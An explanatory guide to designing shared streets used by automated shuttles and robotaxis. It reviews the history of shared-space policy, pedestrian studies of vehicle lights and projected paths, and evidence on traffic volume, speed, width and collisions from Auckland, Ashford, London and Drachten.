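# Designing shared spaces for automated vehicles: when to use separation, signs and marked pick-up zones

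## What a shared space is and what changes when the vehicle has no driver

A shared space is a street or square where pedestrians and vehicles use the same surface, with few or no kerbs, markings, signs or signals. Designers have built them in town centres and at busy junctions, and many narrow old streets work the same way without having been planned to. Since the mid-2010s, operators have also run automated vehicles in places like these. An automated vehicle drives itself on the route or in the area where it operates.

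Shared space has no settled definition. The Department for Transport's *Shared Space* (2011), the British government's guidance to local authorities, defines it by purpose, as a street designed to make walking easier and more comfortable by reducing the dominance of motor vehicles. In *Shared space*, a 2012 critique, Moody and Melia ask whether a scheme that fails to help pedestrians would then still count as one. They prefer to define it by layout alone, as a street with as little demarcation between vehicles and pedestrians as possible. Their definition suits automated vehicles better, because the practical problem is which physical cues are missing. One such cue is the difference in height between footway and carriageway. A street without it is said in Britain to have a "level surface", but a street that keeps a low kerb can still be a shared space.

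### Pedestrian streets, living streets and shared zones

A pedestrian street bars motor traffic, usually with exceptions for emergency vehicles and for deliveries at set hours. If a council also exempts an automated shuttle, the street physically becomes a shared space, but the people walking there have learned to expect no traffic.

A living street is a residential street whose layout keeps through traffic out and slows the cars that remain. The Dutch version, the *woonerf*, began in Delft. *A Woonerf Walk* (The Ranty Highwayman, 2026) describes how residents there tore up the paving to put obstacles in drivers' way. Dutch law lets people walk and play across the full width of a woonerf and limits vehicles to 15 km/h. The drivers are mostly residents and their visitors.

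In Australia and New Zealand, a shared zone is a legal category. Signs mark where it starts and ends, the speed limit is typically 10 km/h, and drivers must give way to pedestrians everywhere inside it. New Zealand also forbids pedestrians from unduly impeding vehicles. Swiss law does not allow streets where nobody has priority, so Swiss towns build "encounter zones" where pedestrians have priority.

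Drivers in an Australian shared zone must by law give way to anyone on foot, so an engineer programming an automated vehicle can start from that rule. British shared spaces have no equivalent. Pedestrians and drivers have an equal right to be on the carriageway, and they work out who goes first as they meet. An engineer programming a vehicle for a British high street therefore has to decide when it should give way, and pedestrians have no way of knowing what the engineer decided.

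### Why uncertainty was supposed to help

The absence of a priority rule was deliberate. Hans Monderman (1945–2008), a traffic engineer in the Dutch province of Friesland, thought that drivers who have signs, signals and lane lines to obey stop paying attention to the people nearby. Without them, he reasoned, drivers no longer know who goes first, so they have to slow down and watch everyone else. He expected much of this to happen face to face. The Global Cycling Network's *Anarchy, utopia, and failure* (2023), a hostile history of the movement, quotes him as saying that drivers in doubt "tend to seek eye contact with other road users".

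The Department for Transport described the mechanism more fully. Where pedestrians can cross anywhere, drivers meet a different scene on every trip and grow more cautious because they cannot predict what people will do. As speeds fall, more drivers give way, so more pedestrians walk out into the carriageway, which slows the traffic further. On this account, the presence of people in the street slows drivers and gets them to give way, as signs and signals do elsewhere. The Department advised designing for speeds of no more than 20 mph (32 km/h), and preferably less than 15 mph (24 km/h).

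Whether drivers on busy streets behave like this is disputed. Moody and Melia note that Monderman wanted to reduce accidents and congestion, and that the Dutch towns where he worked already had extensive separate routes for people walking and cycling, so his uncertain junctions were part of a mostly orderly network. Later advocates tended to leave out this background.

### The British guidance and its withdrawal

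Britain took up the idea enthusiastically, largely through the architect Ben Hamilton-Baillie, and the 2011 guidance gave it official standing. Organisations of blind and partially sighted people objected, mainly to the loss of the kerb. Holmes, a Conservative peer, called the approach "completely disastrous" in *Government must act on dangerous ‘shared space’ projects*, an article for a House of Lords debate on 15 October 2015. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Shared Spaces* (2015), the minister who replied defended the guidance but conceded that level surfaces do not suit every street.

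That position lasted less than three years. In January 2018 the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), a professional body, published a review that suggested replacing the term "shared space" with three narrower ones: pedestrian prioritised, informal and enhanced streets. In April the National Federation of the Blind of the UK took a petition to the Prime Minister, backed by 48 other organisations. In July the government asked councils to pause new schemes with a level surface and, as Highways Magazine reported, announced that it would temporarily withdraw the 2011 guidance.

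The pause covers less than people often assume. *Shared space schemes* (Malthouse and Ghani, 2018), a letter that two ministers sent to council chief executives that September, limits it to level-surface schemes still at the design stage, in places with a lot of both walking and driving, such as high streets and town centres. It does not cover pedestrian zones, new residential areas, quiet existing streets such as mews, or schemes that remove signs and signals but have no level surface. Some councils therefore still allow level surfaces. Surrey County Council's *6.2 Continuous level surface streets*, for example, provides for narrow, lightly trafficked streets with no defined carriageway, and for others where a low or flush kerb marks out an advisory pavement.

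The pause covers a level-surface scheme that mixes an automated shuttle with ordinary traffic on a British high street. It exempts a shuttle on an existing pedestrian street, even though people there may be less likely to expect vehicles. The council's duties under equality law apply in both places.

Seven years after the pause began, Lightwood (2025), in *Shared Spaces*, a transport minister's written answer to Parliament, confirmed that it "is still the position". The *Manual for Streets*, the general design guide for British streets, dates from 2007 and has a companion volume from 2010. A new edition may replace the pause, and the Department circulated a draft in January 2026. Huseyin (2026), in *Draft of long-awaited new Manual for Streets lacks ‘technical clarity’*, reported that some practitioners thought the draft read more like a discussion document than working guidance. In April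 the Department for Transport's *Better Connected*, a strategy for transport in England, promised the new manual again. But that June, Lightwood (2026), answering a question about street design in *Roads*, still advised using the two old volumes. *A best practice guide to community consultation and engagement* (2025), from Active Travel England, the government's walking and cycling agency, still listed them after an update in September 2026. So a British designer planning for automated vehicles in late 2026 works from general manuals that predate the vehicles, and from a pause that concerns kerbs and was not written with driverless traffic in mind.

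### Shuttles and robotaxis

Two kinds of automated vehicle are likely to turn up in a shared space, and they move differently.

A shuttle is a small, slow vehicle that follows a fixed route, often with an operator on board who can stop it. The typical shuttle in the 2014–2023 trials was a glass-sided box that carried around a dozen people and had no driver's seat. Manufacturers built these shuttles for 25 km/h or more, but in service they mostly ran at 10 to 20 km/h, and slower among crowds. Before the service opens, engineers drive the route by hand while laser scanners record the surroundings. They then draw a line on the resulting map and set a speed for each stretch and a position for each stop. The shuttle keeps to that line within a few centimetres, and slows or stops if its sensors detect a person or a parked van in a zone ahead. Many early models could not steer around the van, so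 the operator had to take over with a hand-held controller. The shuttle's path is therefore almost perfectly predictable, but only to people who know where the line runs, and nothing on the ground of an unmarked square shows it.

A robotaxi is an automated car that carries passengers on request between points they choose. It drives at the speed of ordinary city traffic, up to the posted limit, which in American cities is often 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), and slows for people and obstacles. It follows no fixed line, so it can pull around a van that would have stopped an early shuttle. Its software picks a route from a map, then recalculates the next few seconds of movement many times a second, using predictions of where nearby people and vehicles will go. The passenger asks for a pick-up point in an app and the software looks for a suitable place close to it, which may not be where the last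 robotaxi stopped. On a conventional street, cars stop beside the kerb. In a shared space without kerbs or bays, the software has fewer conventional stopping places to choose from, and pedestrians have fewer clues about where the car will stop.

### What goes and what comes with the driver

A pedestrian facing an automated vehicle cannot make eye contact with a driver, wave the driver on, or notice that the driver is looking at a phone. Worse, the pedestrian may see a person inside whose face gives no clue to what the vehicle will do, because a shuttle's operator may be talking to passengers and the person in a robotaxi's front seat is only a passenger.

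How much this matters depends on how much pedestrians relied on the driver's face, and the Department for Transport contradicted Monderman on that point. Its researchers saw no one in shared spaces negotiating by eye contact, which is hard to make through a windscreen at a distance. Instead, drivers slowed for people who looked about to cross, often before those people had noticed the car. If that is right, the main loss is the driver's ability to read pedestrians, and software can recover some of it. A robotaxi that predicts a step into the road can slow early. A shuttle that reacts only to its detection zone does not slow for a person hesitating just outside it, then brakes sharply when that person steps in.

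Automated vehicles also have advantages. They keep to the speed their engineers set, and they have no driver who might be tired, late or angry. Much of the anger at British shared spaces was about drivers who used the weight of their cars to push through. An automated vehicle can also start braking sooner. A vehicle's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the rate of braking. Suppose braking of 5 metres per second squared, a delay of 1.5 seconds for a human driver and half a second for an automated system. From 20 mph the human needs about 21 metres and the automated vehicle about 12.5. From 10 mph the figures are roughly 9 and 4. These delays are assumptions for illustration, but over a wide range of them a human at 10 mph stops in less distance than an automated vehicle at 20. Halving the speed therefore shortens the stopping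 distance more than reacting faster does, and an operator can simply set a lower speed. Hard braking can throw shuttle passengers from their feet or seats.

Monderman's argument that uncertainty makes drivers more careful also fails, at least partly, when the vehicle has no driver. Software slows for the people its sensors detect and for the limits in its map, so bare paving will not make it more careful. Pedestrians now bear the uncertainty. There may be other good reasons to keep the street bare, such as its looks, the freedom to wander, or the human drivers who still use it.

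### The remedies in dispute

If bare paving no longer slows the vehicle, a designer might restore some of the missing cues. The Department for Transport found that people mix more when there is less demarcation, so most of the five remedies under consideration work against the original idea to some degree.

Separation keeps vehicles and pedestrians apart with a kerb, a barrier, planting or a lane reserved for the vehicle. It is the strongest measure, but it removes most of what makes the space shared. Path marking uses a line, a change of paving or a light to show where the vehicle drives, and people can still walk there. It works well for a shuttle on a fixed line but rather badly for a robotaxi, and some designers worry that people will read any marked strip as a road and keep off it. Signs can warn that automated vehicles use the area. The vehicle can also show what it is doing with lights,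 displays or sounds, which researchers call an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. Signs and eHMIs don't change the paving, but people have to notice and understand them. A pick-up zone is a marked place where the vehicle stops for passengers to get in and out. It lets people know where the vehicle will stop, but some passengers have to walk to or from it.

People who disagree about these remedies are often weighing different concerns. Safety covers collisions, injuries and conflicts, which are encounters where two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Efficiency concerns the time that vehicles, their passengers and people on foot lose to one another. The third concern, whether people in the space feel that they are in the vehicle's path, is harder to measure and can vary independently of the other two. For example, a shuttle that stops whenever anyone comes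 within two metres will hit very few people but will run late, and someone at a café table may still keep looking round to check whether their chair is on its route.

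## What pedestrians need to be able to tell

Pedestrian clarity is how well people on foot can tell what an automated vehicle is going to do. They need to know whether an automated vehicle is present, where it will go, who gives way and where it will stop. A remedy that makes one of these clear may leave the others unclear. For example, a line on the paving might reassure someone at a café table who is worried that their chair is on the shuttle's route, but it would do little for a person who wants to cross the square and doesn't know whether the shuttle will stop for them.

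### Is one here, and where will it go?

Signs at the entrances to a street can warn people that automated vehicles use it. Someone who has been sitting there for an hour also needs to notice when one is coming, by seeing or hearing it, perhaps with the help of an external signal on the vehicle (eHMI).

Pedestrians often fail to notice an approaching vehicle. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol (2024) analysed video from a small electric vehicle that a person drove round the University of Sydney campus 52 times between March 2018 and April 2019. It crossed two pedestrian areas and an underground car park at about 7.6 km/h. In about 5.6 hours of video, the researchers counted 304 occasions when someone reacted to the vehicle. People changed course in 108 of these (36%) and stopped to let it pass in 22 (7%). In 29, people using their phones had not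 seen it coming, and most of them then moved abruptly. Once, a wheelchair user and two helpers blocked a narrow entrance for two and a half minutes, unaware of the vehicle until a passer-by told them. The count leaves out people who never reacted, so it probably understates how many did not notice. A sign at the edge of the campus would have done little to help the phone users, who needed a warning as the vehicle approached.

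Path marking and separation both show where a vehicle will go. A robotaxi has no fixed line, so a designer can only mark the strip it has to stay within, if there is one. The vehicle could also project its path onto the ground. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, simulated small vehicles that projected their next three seconds of travel, and had 18 people walk among them in virtual reality. When there were several vehicles, participants felt safer and trusted them more if they could see the projected paths. But nine participants had trouble reading the projections quickly enough when the vehicles changed what they were doing. The researchers did not test a projector outdoors, where bright daylight could wash out the image.

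### Who gives way, and where will it stop?

In an Australian shared zone, the law sets who gives way, and a sign can remind people of it. Where there is no rule, people make different assumptions about priority. According to Wang and colleagues, pedestrians in the European CityMobil2 shuttle trials thought they had priority where the road had no markings. Of the 18 participants in Yue and colleagues' study, eight felt that pedestrians should come first in a shared space and that the projected vehicle paths invaded their space. Six thought neither side had absolute priority and saw letting a vehicle go first as a courtesy. The projections showed participants where the vehicle was heading but did not settle whether it had priority.

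Human drivers and pedestrians have this difficulty too. *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (2020) reports observations of 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a British car park. Uncertainty was greatest when the pedestrian did not look towards the driver, and drivers responded to pedestrians by slowing without quite stopping. If an automated vehicle creeps forward in the same way, a pedestrian has little evidence of whether it will stop. Its operator could add an external signal that means "stopping for you", or make the vehicle slow earlier and more obviously, which needs no new equipment.

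A pick-up zone shows where the vehicle will stop for passengers. This also matters to passers-by, because a vehicle standing in an open square may be yielding, letting someone out or broken down, and these look much alike from outside. Without the projections, participants in Yue and colleagues' study often thought a yielding vehicle had broken down. A vehicle standing in a marked bay should be easier to interpret.

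None of this works unless people take the information in. *Pedestrian Behavior in Shared Spaces with Autonomous Vehicles* (Prédhumeau, Spalanzani and Dugdale, 2023) divides pedestrian behaviour into perceiving, thinking and feeling, and acting. People may miss a sign, or understand it and step out anyway.

### The Sydney pod study

The clearest requests from pedestrians for signs, marked ground and fixed stopping places come from *Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2022), a study mainly about lights for an automated pod. Hoggenmueller, Tomitsch and Worrall, of the University of Sydney, spent eight months designing the lights with engineers and urban planners.

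The pod was a working two-passenger vehicle intended for speeds under 40 km/h. It looked like a small shuttle, but in the researchers' scenario it worked like a robotaxi that passengers ordered through an app. The team started from four needs that Owensby and colleagues identified in 2018 for people using such a service: to recognise their vehicle, and to know its current status, what it intends to do and that it is aware of them. Only the vehicle or a phone can meet most of these needs. Paving, signs and bays can help answer the four questions about the street before any vehicle arrives, so they are more useful to a designer who has no say over the vehicle.

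A U-shaped strip of LEDs ran round the pod's front window. It pulsed slowly while the pod was driving, swept from side to side when the pod was pulling over, and faded in and out along its whole length when it was safe to board. If someone stepped in front, the light spread across the strip and turned yellow. Waiting passengers could recognise their own pod by the strip's usual colour. The team avoided red and green because specialists in earlier workshops had disagreed about what those colours meant.

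The researchers filmed the pod with a 360-degree camera on a campus avenue without road markings, shared by pedestrians, cyclists and maintenance vehicles. They filmed at dusk so that the lights would show up. Safety rules required a licensed operator on board, so the researchers removed the steering wheel and had the operator pose as a passenger. In the first of three scenes, the pod drives past. In the second, it pulls over for another passenger. In the third, it comes to pick up the viewer, stopping on the way for a pedestrian who crosses in front of it.

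Fourteen people aged 21 to 55 watched the film, which lasted 2 minutes 19 seconds, in a virtual-reality headset. Beforehand they saw a mock-up of the app, which showed that their pod was about two minutes away and that its colour was purple. The researchers then interviewed each person for just under nine minutes on average about the lights, their trust in the pod and the service in general.

Most of the 14 thought an accident unlikely, and none objected to sharing the avenue with automated vehicles. Nine said they trusted the pod because they had seen how it behaved towards other pedestrians, and three mentioned its low speed. One would have been comfortable with it going much faster because there were so few people around.

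Even so, several participants wanted signs, or some separation between the pod and pedestrians. They wanted this partly for safety, since pedestrians ought to know that they are sharing the space with an automated vehicle, and partly for efficiency. One participant said that if you know that something will always stop for you, you will "just do what you want to do", and Hoggenmueller and colleagues worried that a pod among such people would constantly have to stop.

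Two women were more specific. One said that nothing distinguished the roadway from where people were standing, and she felt she was in the vehicle's path. The other noticed there was no sign for the pod to stop at and took this to mean that "it can stop anywhere". This made her feel insecure, and she expected it to stop at a definite place, such as a pick-up area. The interviewers' three topics did not include paving or signs, so the participants seem to have raised these points themselves, which gives their remarks some extra weight.

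Ten people remembered the yellow warning light and ten remembered that colour identified the pod, although all but one had trouble telling their purple pod from the other passenger's blue one. Only one person mentioned the slow pulse that marked ordinary driving, and that person had ignored it. One participant found the sweeping light for pulling over more intuitive than an indicator, while another found it "way too abstract". The first also kept waving at the filmed pod, and said afterwards that she would have liked to know she was influencing it. The researchers concluded that an area might still need signs, road markings and dedicated stopping points even if its vehicles had lights.

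### The S-shaped approach

The pod's software kept it near the middle of the avenue and, when a passenger was waiting, drove it towards them in a straight line. Members of the project team who tried this out before filming began found it threatening. The engineers therefore recorded a human driver pulling over to the side of the avenue in an S-shaped curve, and had the pod follow the recording. A separate system, the "virtual bumper", slowed the pod if an obstacle came into or near its path.

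A vehicle that drives straight towards a person points at them until it stops, and they have to trust that it will stop. A vehicle on an S-curve turns towards the edge of the street and then straightens, so by the end it is travelling alongside the person. On an ordinary street, the kerb already makes drivers approach this way.

Eight of the 14 participants commented on the pod's approach or where it stopped, and their opinions differed. Two felt it was about to run them over. One of these, the woman who felt she was standing in its path, said a taxi or a human-driven car would have moved towards a kerb more smoothly. Five others were more positive. One man thought the pod had stopped so far away that he wasn't sure it had come for him, though he could not say what a reasonable distance would be. The article quotes P10 both as "really wary and alert" and as finding the manoeuvre "quite predictable",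 so either a label is wrong or P10 felt differently about the two pick-ups.

The 14 interviewees never saw the straight approach, so the case for the S-curve rests on the team's informal trials. The interviews show only that some people still dislike the curve. The effect of its shape also can't be separated from that of the pod's speed or final distance, and any of these might have frightened people.

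### What the interviews leave open

Hoggenmueller and colleagues tested lights. They showed everyone the same avenue and made no version with signs, a painted path or a marked bay. They report that "several" participants asked for these things and explained why, but give no number. Without a comparison, the study can't show whether participants would have felt better with these features, let alone whether the pod would have had fewer conflicts. The researchers also note that the group was small and that, with so many features in one film, they could not always trace a reaction to a particular design decision.

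The participants were playing passengers and had just seen on the app that a pod was on its way, so they already knew that an automated vehicle was around. Their interviews are therefore weak evidence of whether a passer-by would have realised this. In the last scene the pod was heading for them, so the woman who felt that she was in its path was partly right. She also could not step aside, because a viewer cannot move around inside a 360-degree film. Someone walking past a real pod might feel much less exposed than she did.

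### Feeling exposed and being at risk

Pedestrians feel exposed when they think the vehicle may come through where they are. Their actual risk is the chance that it will hit them, which depends on its speed, its path, how well it detects people and what they do. The Sydney interviews are about feelings, so they are not evidence of how reliably the pod detects people.

In *Gap acceptance study of pedestrians crossing between platooning autonomous vehicles*, Woodman, Lu and colleagues (2019) compared two street layouts, which the Sydney team did not do. Their 28 participants, in Britain, stood in a virtual street while four pods went past in a row, at speeds from 1 to 16 km/h and with gaps of two to five seconds. In one version the pods used a single-lane road with a raised pavement and markings, and in the other, people and pods shared an unmarked surface of block paving. After each row, the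 participants said whether they would cross between the pods and rated how safe they felt out of five.

Pedestrians felt less safe on the shared surface than on the road, with average ratings of 4.06 and 4.53, yet they were more willing to cross between the pods there, accepting 201 of 448 gaps against 153 of 448 on the road. In interviews, several said that without a pavement they had no boundary between themselves and the pods and could not tell where the pods would go. The far side seemed safer than where they were standing, so they would cross to get away. None said they would step back. People grew more comfortable once they had seen the path the first pod took, and one said painted lines would have made them more confident about where it was going.

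So a bare surface may lead people to step into gaps between moving vehicles because it makes them uneasy. If that happens in real streets, feeling exposed is itself a safety problem. The size of the effect is doubtful, though. The participants only said what they would do, and people tend to take more risks in a simulation. They also appear to have seen the road first and the shared surface after a break, so some may have grown bolder with practice. Practice is less likely to explain the lower safety ratings, since familiarity would normally raise them.

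Pedestrians can also feel more or less safe when the vehicle's behaviour hasn't changed. In *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) put 25 people in a virtual version of a shared space in Sydney, where a pod approached at 2 metres per second and always stopped about 2 metres away. Only the lights changed. Participants tended to feel safer with lights they found more attractive. The favourite, which 12 of them ranked first, lit up the paving tiles as the pod rolled over them. The lit tiles showed only where the pod already was, but participants often took them for its planned path or for a boundary between safe and unsafe ground. Someone standing just ahead of the lit tiles could therefore feel safe while being directly in the pod's way.

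Hulse (2023) notes in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* that researchers have also predicted that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around automated vehicles and so take more risks. Some people in the campus videos felt no danger because they did not know a vehicle was there. One man walking ahead of the vehicle turned to go back and was startled to find it close behind him.

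## Deciding whether vehicles and pedestrians should mix

Before choosing signs, markings or bays, a designer has to decide whether vehicles should share space with pedestrians. That depends mainly on the number of vehicles per hour, their speed, the width of the space and the number of pedestrians. Most of the evidence comes from streets with human drivers where councils removed the kerbs. Some findings concern the traffic itself and should also apply to automated vehicles, but others depend on how cautious the drivers were and may not.

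### Auckland

Auckland rebuilt Elliott Street, in its city centre, as a shared space in 2011. In *Safety Performance Study of Shared Pedestrian and Vehicle Space in New Zealand*, Karndacharuk, Wilson and Dunn (2014) compared video and traffic counts from 2010 with those from 2011 and 2012. According to Hulse's summary of the results, vehicles took priority in 91% of encounters with pedestrians before the conversion, and pedestrians took priority in 52% of encounters in the first year after it and 53% in the second. Speeds were less satisfactory, and Karndacharuk and colleagues concluded that the layout also needed traffic calming, especially at off-peak times.

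Royce (2017), in *Pedestrianised 'Shared Spaces' Auckland CBD*, reviewed the city centre's shared streets for its transport authority and found a less favourable result for Elliott Street. Only 28% of drivers there yielded to pedestrians, the lowest share on any of the streets. Drivers may have become less considerate once they were used to the layout. The two counts may also differ in method, because Royce put encounters in which both sides gave way in a separate category. Either way, many drivers were not giving way as New Zealand law requires in a shared zone.

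Drivers yielded most often, 63% of the time, on the western part of Fort Street, which also had the most traffic, at 4,914 vehicles a day. More than 780 people an hour walked there, and Royce thought that the crowds, low speeds and queues of cars explained the result. But walking between queued cars is a limited kind of sharing. Royce also found that about 30% of pedestrians on Darby Street and O'Connell Street, which had roughly 1,000 vehicles a day or fewer, walked along the strip that vehicles used. About 10% did so on Federal Street and the eastern part of Fort Street, which had more traffic. Drivers on O'Connell Street were among the fastest in the review, so light traffic seems to have mattered more to pedestrians than small differences in speed.

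Some of Auckland's improvement came from having fewer cars. A 2012 press release, Scoop's *Shared Spaces A Winner For The Public And Business*, reported that traffic around Fort Street fell by over 30% and speeds by more than 25%. Street users there were positive about the change, but the 373 participants in Auckland University of Technology's *Evaluating a shared spaces intervention* still mainly wanted slower traffic, fewer cars and clearer guidance on how drivers should behave.

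### Ashford

Traffic was much heavier in Elwick Square in Ashford, Kent, which opened in 2008 on part of a former one-way ring road. The square carried about 11,000 vehicles a day, and up to 850 an hour, across a wide, level surface of granite setts. The speed limit was 20 mph, and the middle was empty apart from lamp posts.

In early 2011 Moody and Melia filmed 179 people crossing the square. Of these, 56% went round the edge, mostly using three informal crossings, and 17% ran. When a pedestrian and a vehicle were in conflict, the pedestrian gave way at first in 72% of cases. This included 20% in which the driver then gave way and 52% in which the pedestrian waited at the side until the traffic had gone.

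Moody and Melia also interviewed 144 people, stopping every fifth person who passed. Of the 124 who could compare the two layouts, 80% had felt safer with the old one, which had kerbs, guard rails and traffic signals. Familiarity had not made people more satisfied with the new layout, as 83% of daily users wanted changes, compared with 56% of those who came less than once a week.

Pedestrians went first in 48% of the conflicts in Ashford, close to the 52% in Auckland. The researchers probably defined encounters differently, but yielding rates alone are a poor measure anyway, because they leave out everyone who took a longer route to avoid an encounter. Observers can also miss these detours. The government's consultants had earlier reported that all the pedestrians they observed in Elwick Square followed their "desire lines", the routes people would naturally choose. But they had watched only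 30 movements and had drawn the lines afterwards, from where people walked. Moody and Melia, by contrast, divided the square into zones before filming.

### Exhibition Road

Exhibition Road, which runs between the museums of South Kensington in London, is 24 metres wide. Until 2008 it had a 16-metre dual carriageway, partly taken up by parked cars, between two 4-metre footways. The new layout, finished in 2011, has no kerbs. Two-way traffic uses the eastern 8 metres of the old carriageway, and the other 8 metres are for walking, parking and coaches. A strip of ribbed paving 80 centimetres wide marks off the old footways, which are still for pedestrians.

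Kaparias, Hirani and colleagues (2016), in *Pedestrian gap acceptance behaviour in street designs with elements of shared space*, compared 25 hours of video from before a street redesign (August 2008) and after it (October to December 2011). They counted only cases where a pedestrian had to decide whether to cross in front of a vehicle travelling at a steady speed. After the redesign, people accepted shorter gaps in the traffic, though not below three seconds, and crossed more slowly. Older people and adults with children no longer seemed less comfortable than everyone else. The researchers interpreted these changes as a sign of confidence.

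The narrower carriageway probably explains some of why people accepted shorter gaps in traffic. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, crossing 16 metres takes more than 11 seconds and crossing 8 metres takes less than six, so people could accept shorter gaps without being any bolder. Drivers seem to have contributed little, since an earlier study by the same team found that their behaviour did not change. In a separate analysis of the street, Kaparias, Bell and colleagues found that conflicts generally became less frequent, although some specific problems remained. The council restricted nearby Thurloe Street to access traffic, so there were no longer any gap choices to film there.

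### What makes pedestrians comfortable

The difference between Ashford and the other two places may be due as much to their layout as to their traffic. Kaparias, Bell and colleagues (2012) tried to separate such influences with an online survey of 871 people, reported in *Analysing the perceptions of pedestrians and drivers to shared space*. Each person saw up to 16 descriptions of a shared space and said whether they would be comfortable walking around each one. The descriptions varied seven features, each with two settings: vehicle traffic, pedestrian traffic, lighting, wet or dry paving, trees, seats, and whether there were "safe zones" that vehicles could not enter.

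The researchers fitted a logistic model, in which each feature multiplies the odds that someone will say they would be comfortable. Heavy traffic cut the odds to about a fifth. Safe zones nearly tripled them, good lighting doubled them and having many other pedestrians around raised them by half. One example is a British man under 30 who takes the bus regularly, doesn't drive or cycle and has never heard of shared space. On a dry, well-lit street with few other pedestrians, no trees and no seats, the model gives him a 56% chance of being comfortable in light traffic and a 20% chance in heavy traffic. Safe zones raise these to 79% and 43%. In the model, safe zones therefore make up for much of the effect of heavy traffic but not all of it.

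The survey is more useful for ranking these features than for setting limits, because it gave no figure for "heavy" traffic and did not include speed among the seven features. Almost three-quarters of respondents were under 30, and only five used a wheelchair. People over 50 were noticeably less comfortable, so a more representative sample would probably have been warier.

### The figure of 100 vehicles an hour

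According to British guidance, pedestrians stop using the vehicles' route as part of the street, and treat it as a road to cross, when traffic exceeds about 100 vehicles an hour. The figure appears to come from Transport Research Laboratory research on buses in pedestrianised areas. *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design* (Edquist and Corben, 2012), an Australian review, describes an unpublished report from the same laboratory. In that report, people walked only at the edges above a certain flow, which depended on the 85th-percentile speed (the speed that 85% of vehicles do not exceed). Fifty vehicles an hour were enough to keep people out of the middle at 30 mph (48 km/h), but it took more than 200 at 20 mph (32 km/h). So 100 is a reasonable middle value, but the threshold depends heavily on speed. Streets where people kept to the edges also had more collisions,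 even though there were fewer potential conflicts with vehicles.

Some busier shared spaces seem to work. In Norrköping, Sweden, a square rebuilt in 2000 carries 13,500 vehicles a day at average speeds of 16 to 21 km/h, and 70% of the pedestrians surveyed said they could now cross without stopping. Kaparias and colleagues note that the British guidance itself mentions successful schemes with far more than 100 vehicles an hour. These cases are compatible with the 100-vehicle figure if success means getting across easily, because the figure is about whether people will stroll, stand and talk in the vehicles' path.

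A simple calculation shows why traffic discourages them. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of *q* an hour, the chance that none passes in *t* seconds is e^(−*qt*/3600). The table applies this formula to someone who stops for 20 seconds, perhaps to look at a map.

| Vehicles an hour | Average interval | Chance that none passes in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 minutes | 94% |
| 50 | 72 seconds | 76% |
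| 100 | 36 seconds | 57% |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 33% |
| 850 (Ashford's peak) | 4 seconds | 1% |

If two people stop to chat for five minutes, the chance that no vehicle passes them is 37% at 12 vehicles an hour and almost zero at 100. The chance falls smoothly as traffic increases, with no sudden change at 100 vehicles an hour, and a designer who wants people to linger should aim well below that level.

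Twelve shuttles an hour is one every ten minutes in each direction. The formula assumes random arrivals, and shuttles run to a timetable, but this hardly matters at such a low flow. With vehicles exactly five minutes apart, the chance of an undisturbed 20 seconds is 93%. On busier streets, traffic signals tend to release vehicles in bunches, which leaves longer clear spells than the formula predicts. The count has to include every vehicle that uses the space. If 300 vans and taxis an hour already drive through a street, a dozen shuttles an hour will make little difference to how people use it.

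A shuttle's timetable also limits how many vehicles enter the space. The number of robotaxis depends on demand and includes cars on their way to pick someone up, so a council that admits them needs a way to limit how many enter.

### Speed, sight lines and width

Speed matters most when someone appears suddenly. Assume the same half-second delay as before, but gentler braking of 3 metres per second squared to suit a shuttle with standing passengers. An automated vehicle then needs about 2.7 metres to stop from 10 km/h, 7.9 metres from 20 km/h and 15.7 metres from 30 km/h.

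If a child runs out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h stops with more than 2 metres to spare. At 20 km/h it hits the child at about 15 km/h, and at 30 km/h it has barely begun to slow and hits the child at 29 km/h. To choose a safe speed, a designer can measure how far ahead of the vehicle a doorway, planter or loading bay could hide a person. If the nearest is 5 metres ahead, 20 km/h is too fast for that stretch, regardless of any signs.

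Human drivers rarely go as slowly as shared space requires. In Auckland the recommended speed for shared spaces was 10 km/h, but Royce reported 85th-percentile speeds of 20 to 26 km/h, and most of the streets still had a legal limit of 50 km/h. British guidance held that removing kerbs and markings tends to slow traffic by itself. Moody and Melia found that this claim was based on a correlation across ten sites, and pointed out that engineers might have been more willing to remove markings where traffic was already slow. The analysis also left out narrowing and bends, which slow drivers on any street.

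Royce recommended a vehicle strip no wider than 4 metres for one-way traffic and under 5.5 metres for two-way, with no straight stretch longer than 50 metres. The space on either side matters as much. On Darby Street the vehicle strip ran against the buildings on the northern side, so people leaving a doorway stepped straight into it. Fort Lane was only 5 metres wide, so it had no room for a vehicle-free edge, and it worked as a service lane. Edquist and Corben cite a German planner, Heinz, who suggests keeping 30% of the width on each side for pedestrians and sharing the middle 40%. By that rule, a 4-metre vehicle strip needs a street at least 10 metres wide.

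Extra width is not always better. People in the consultants' study in Ashford may have disliked the square partly because it was too wide to cross quickly and had nothing in the middle to shelter behind.

### Collision records

It is unclear whether converting streets to shared space makes them safer. Edquist and Corben collected crash figures for 18 converted sites, mostly in the Netherlands and Britain, and found that crashes fell at some and rose at others. They also report a meta-analysis by Sørensen of 24 sites from ten studies, which found an overall reduction of 17%, with an uncertainty range from a 40% reduction to a 14% increase. Only six of the 24 sites were fully shared spaces, and their results varied too much for Sørensen to combine them.

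Two former signal junctions in the Dutch town of Drachten had opposite safety results after conversion to shared space. The Laweiplein had 31 recorded crashes in the three years before its reconstruction and four injury-free crashes in the three years after, even though traffic grew. But engineers rebuilt it as a roundabout, and roundabouts usually have fewer crashes than signal junctions anyway. The junction of Drift, Torenstraat and Kaden had one minor injury in the four years before conversion, three in the next four and six in the four after that. Most of those injury crashes involved cyclists.

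In Auckland, Royce found that crashes clearly fell on the western part of Fort Street and the lanes beside it, but changed little on Elliott and Darby streets. Federal Street and the eastern part of Fort Street also had fewer crashes. Each had one serious injury, which is too few to show a trend.

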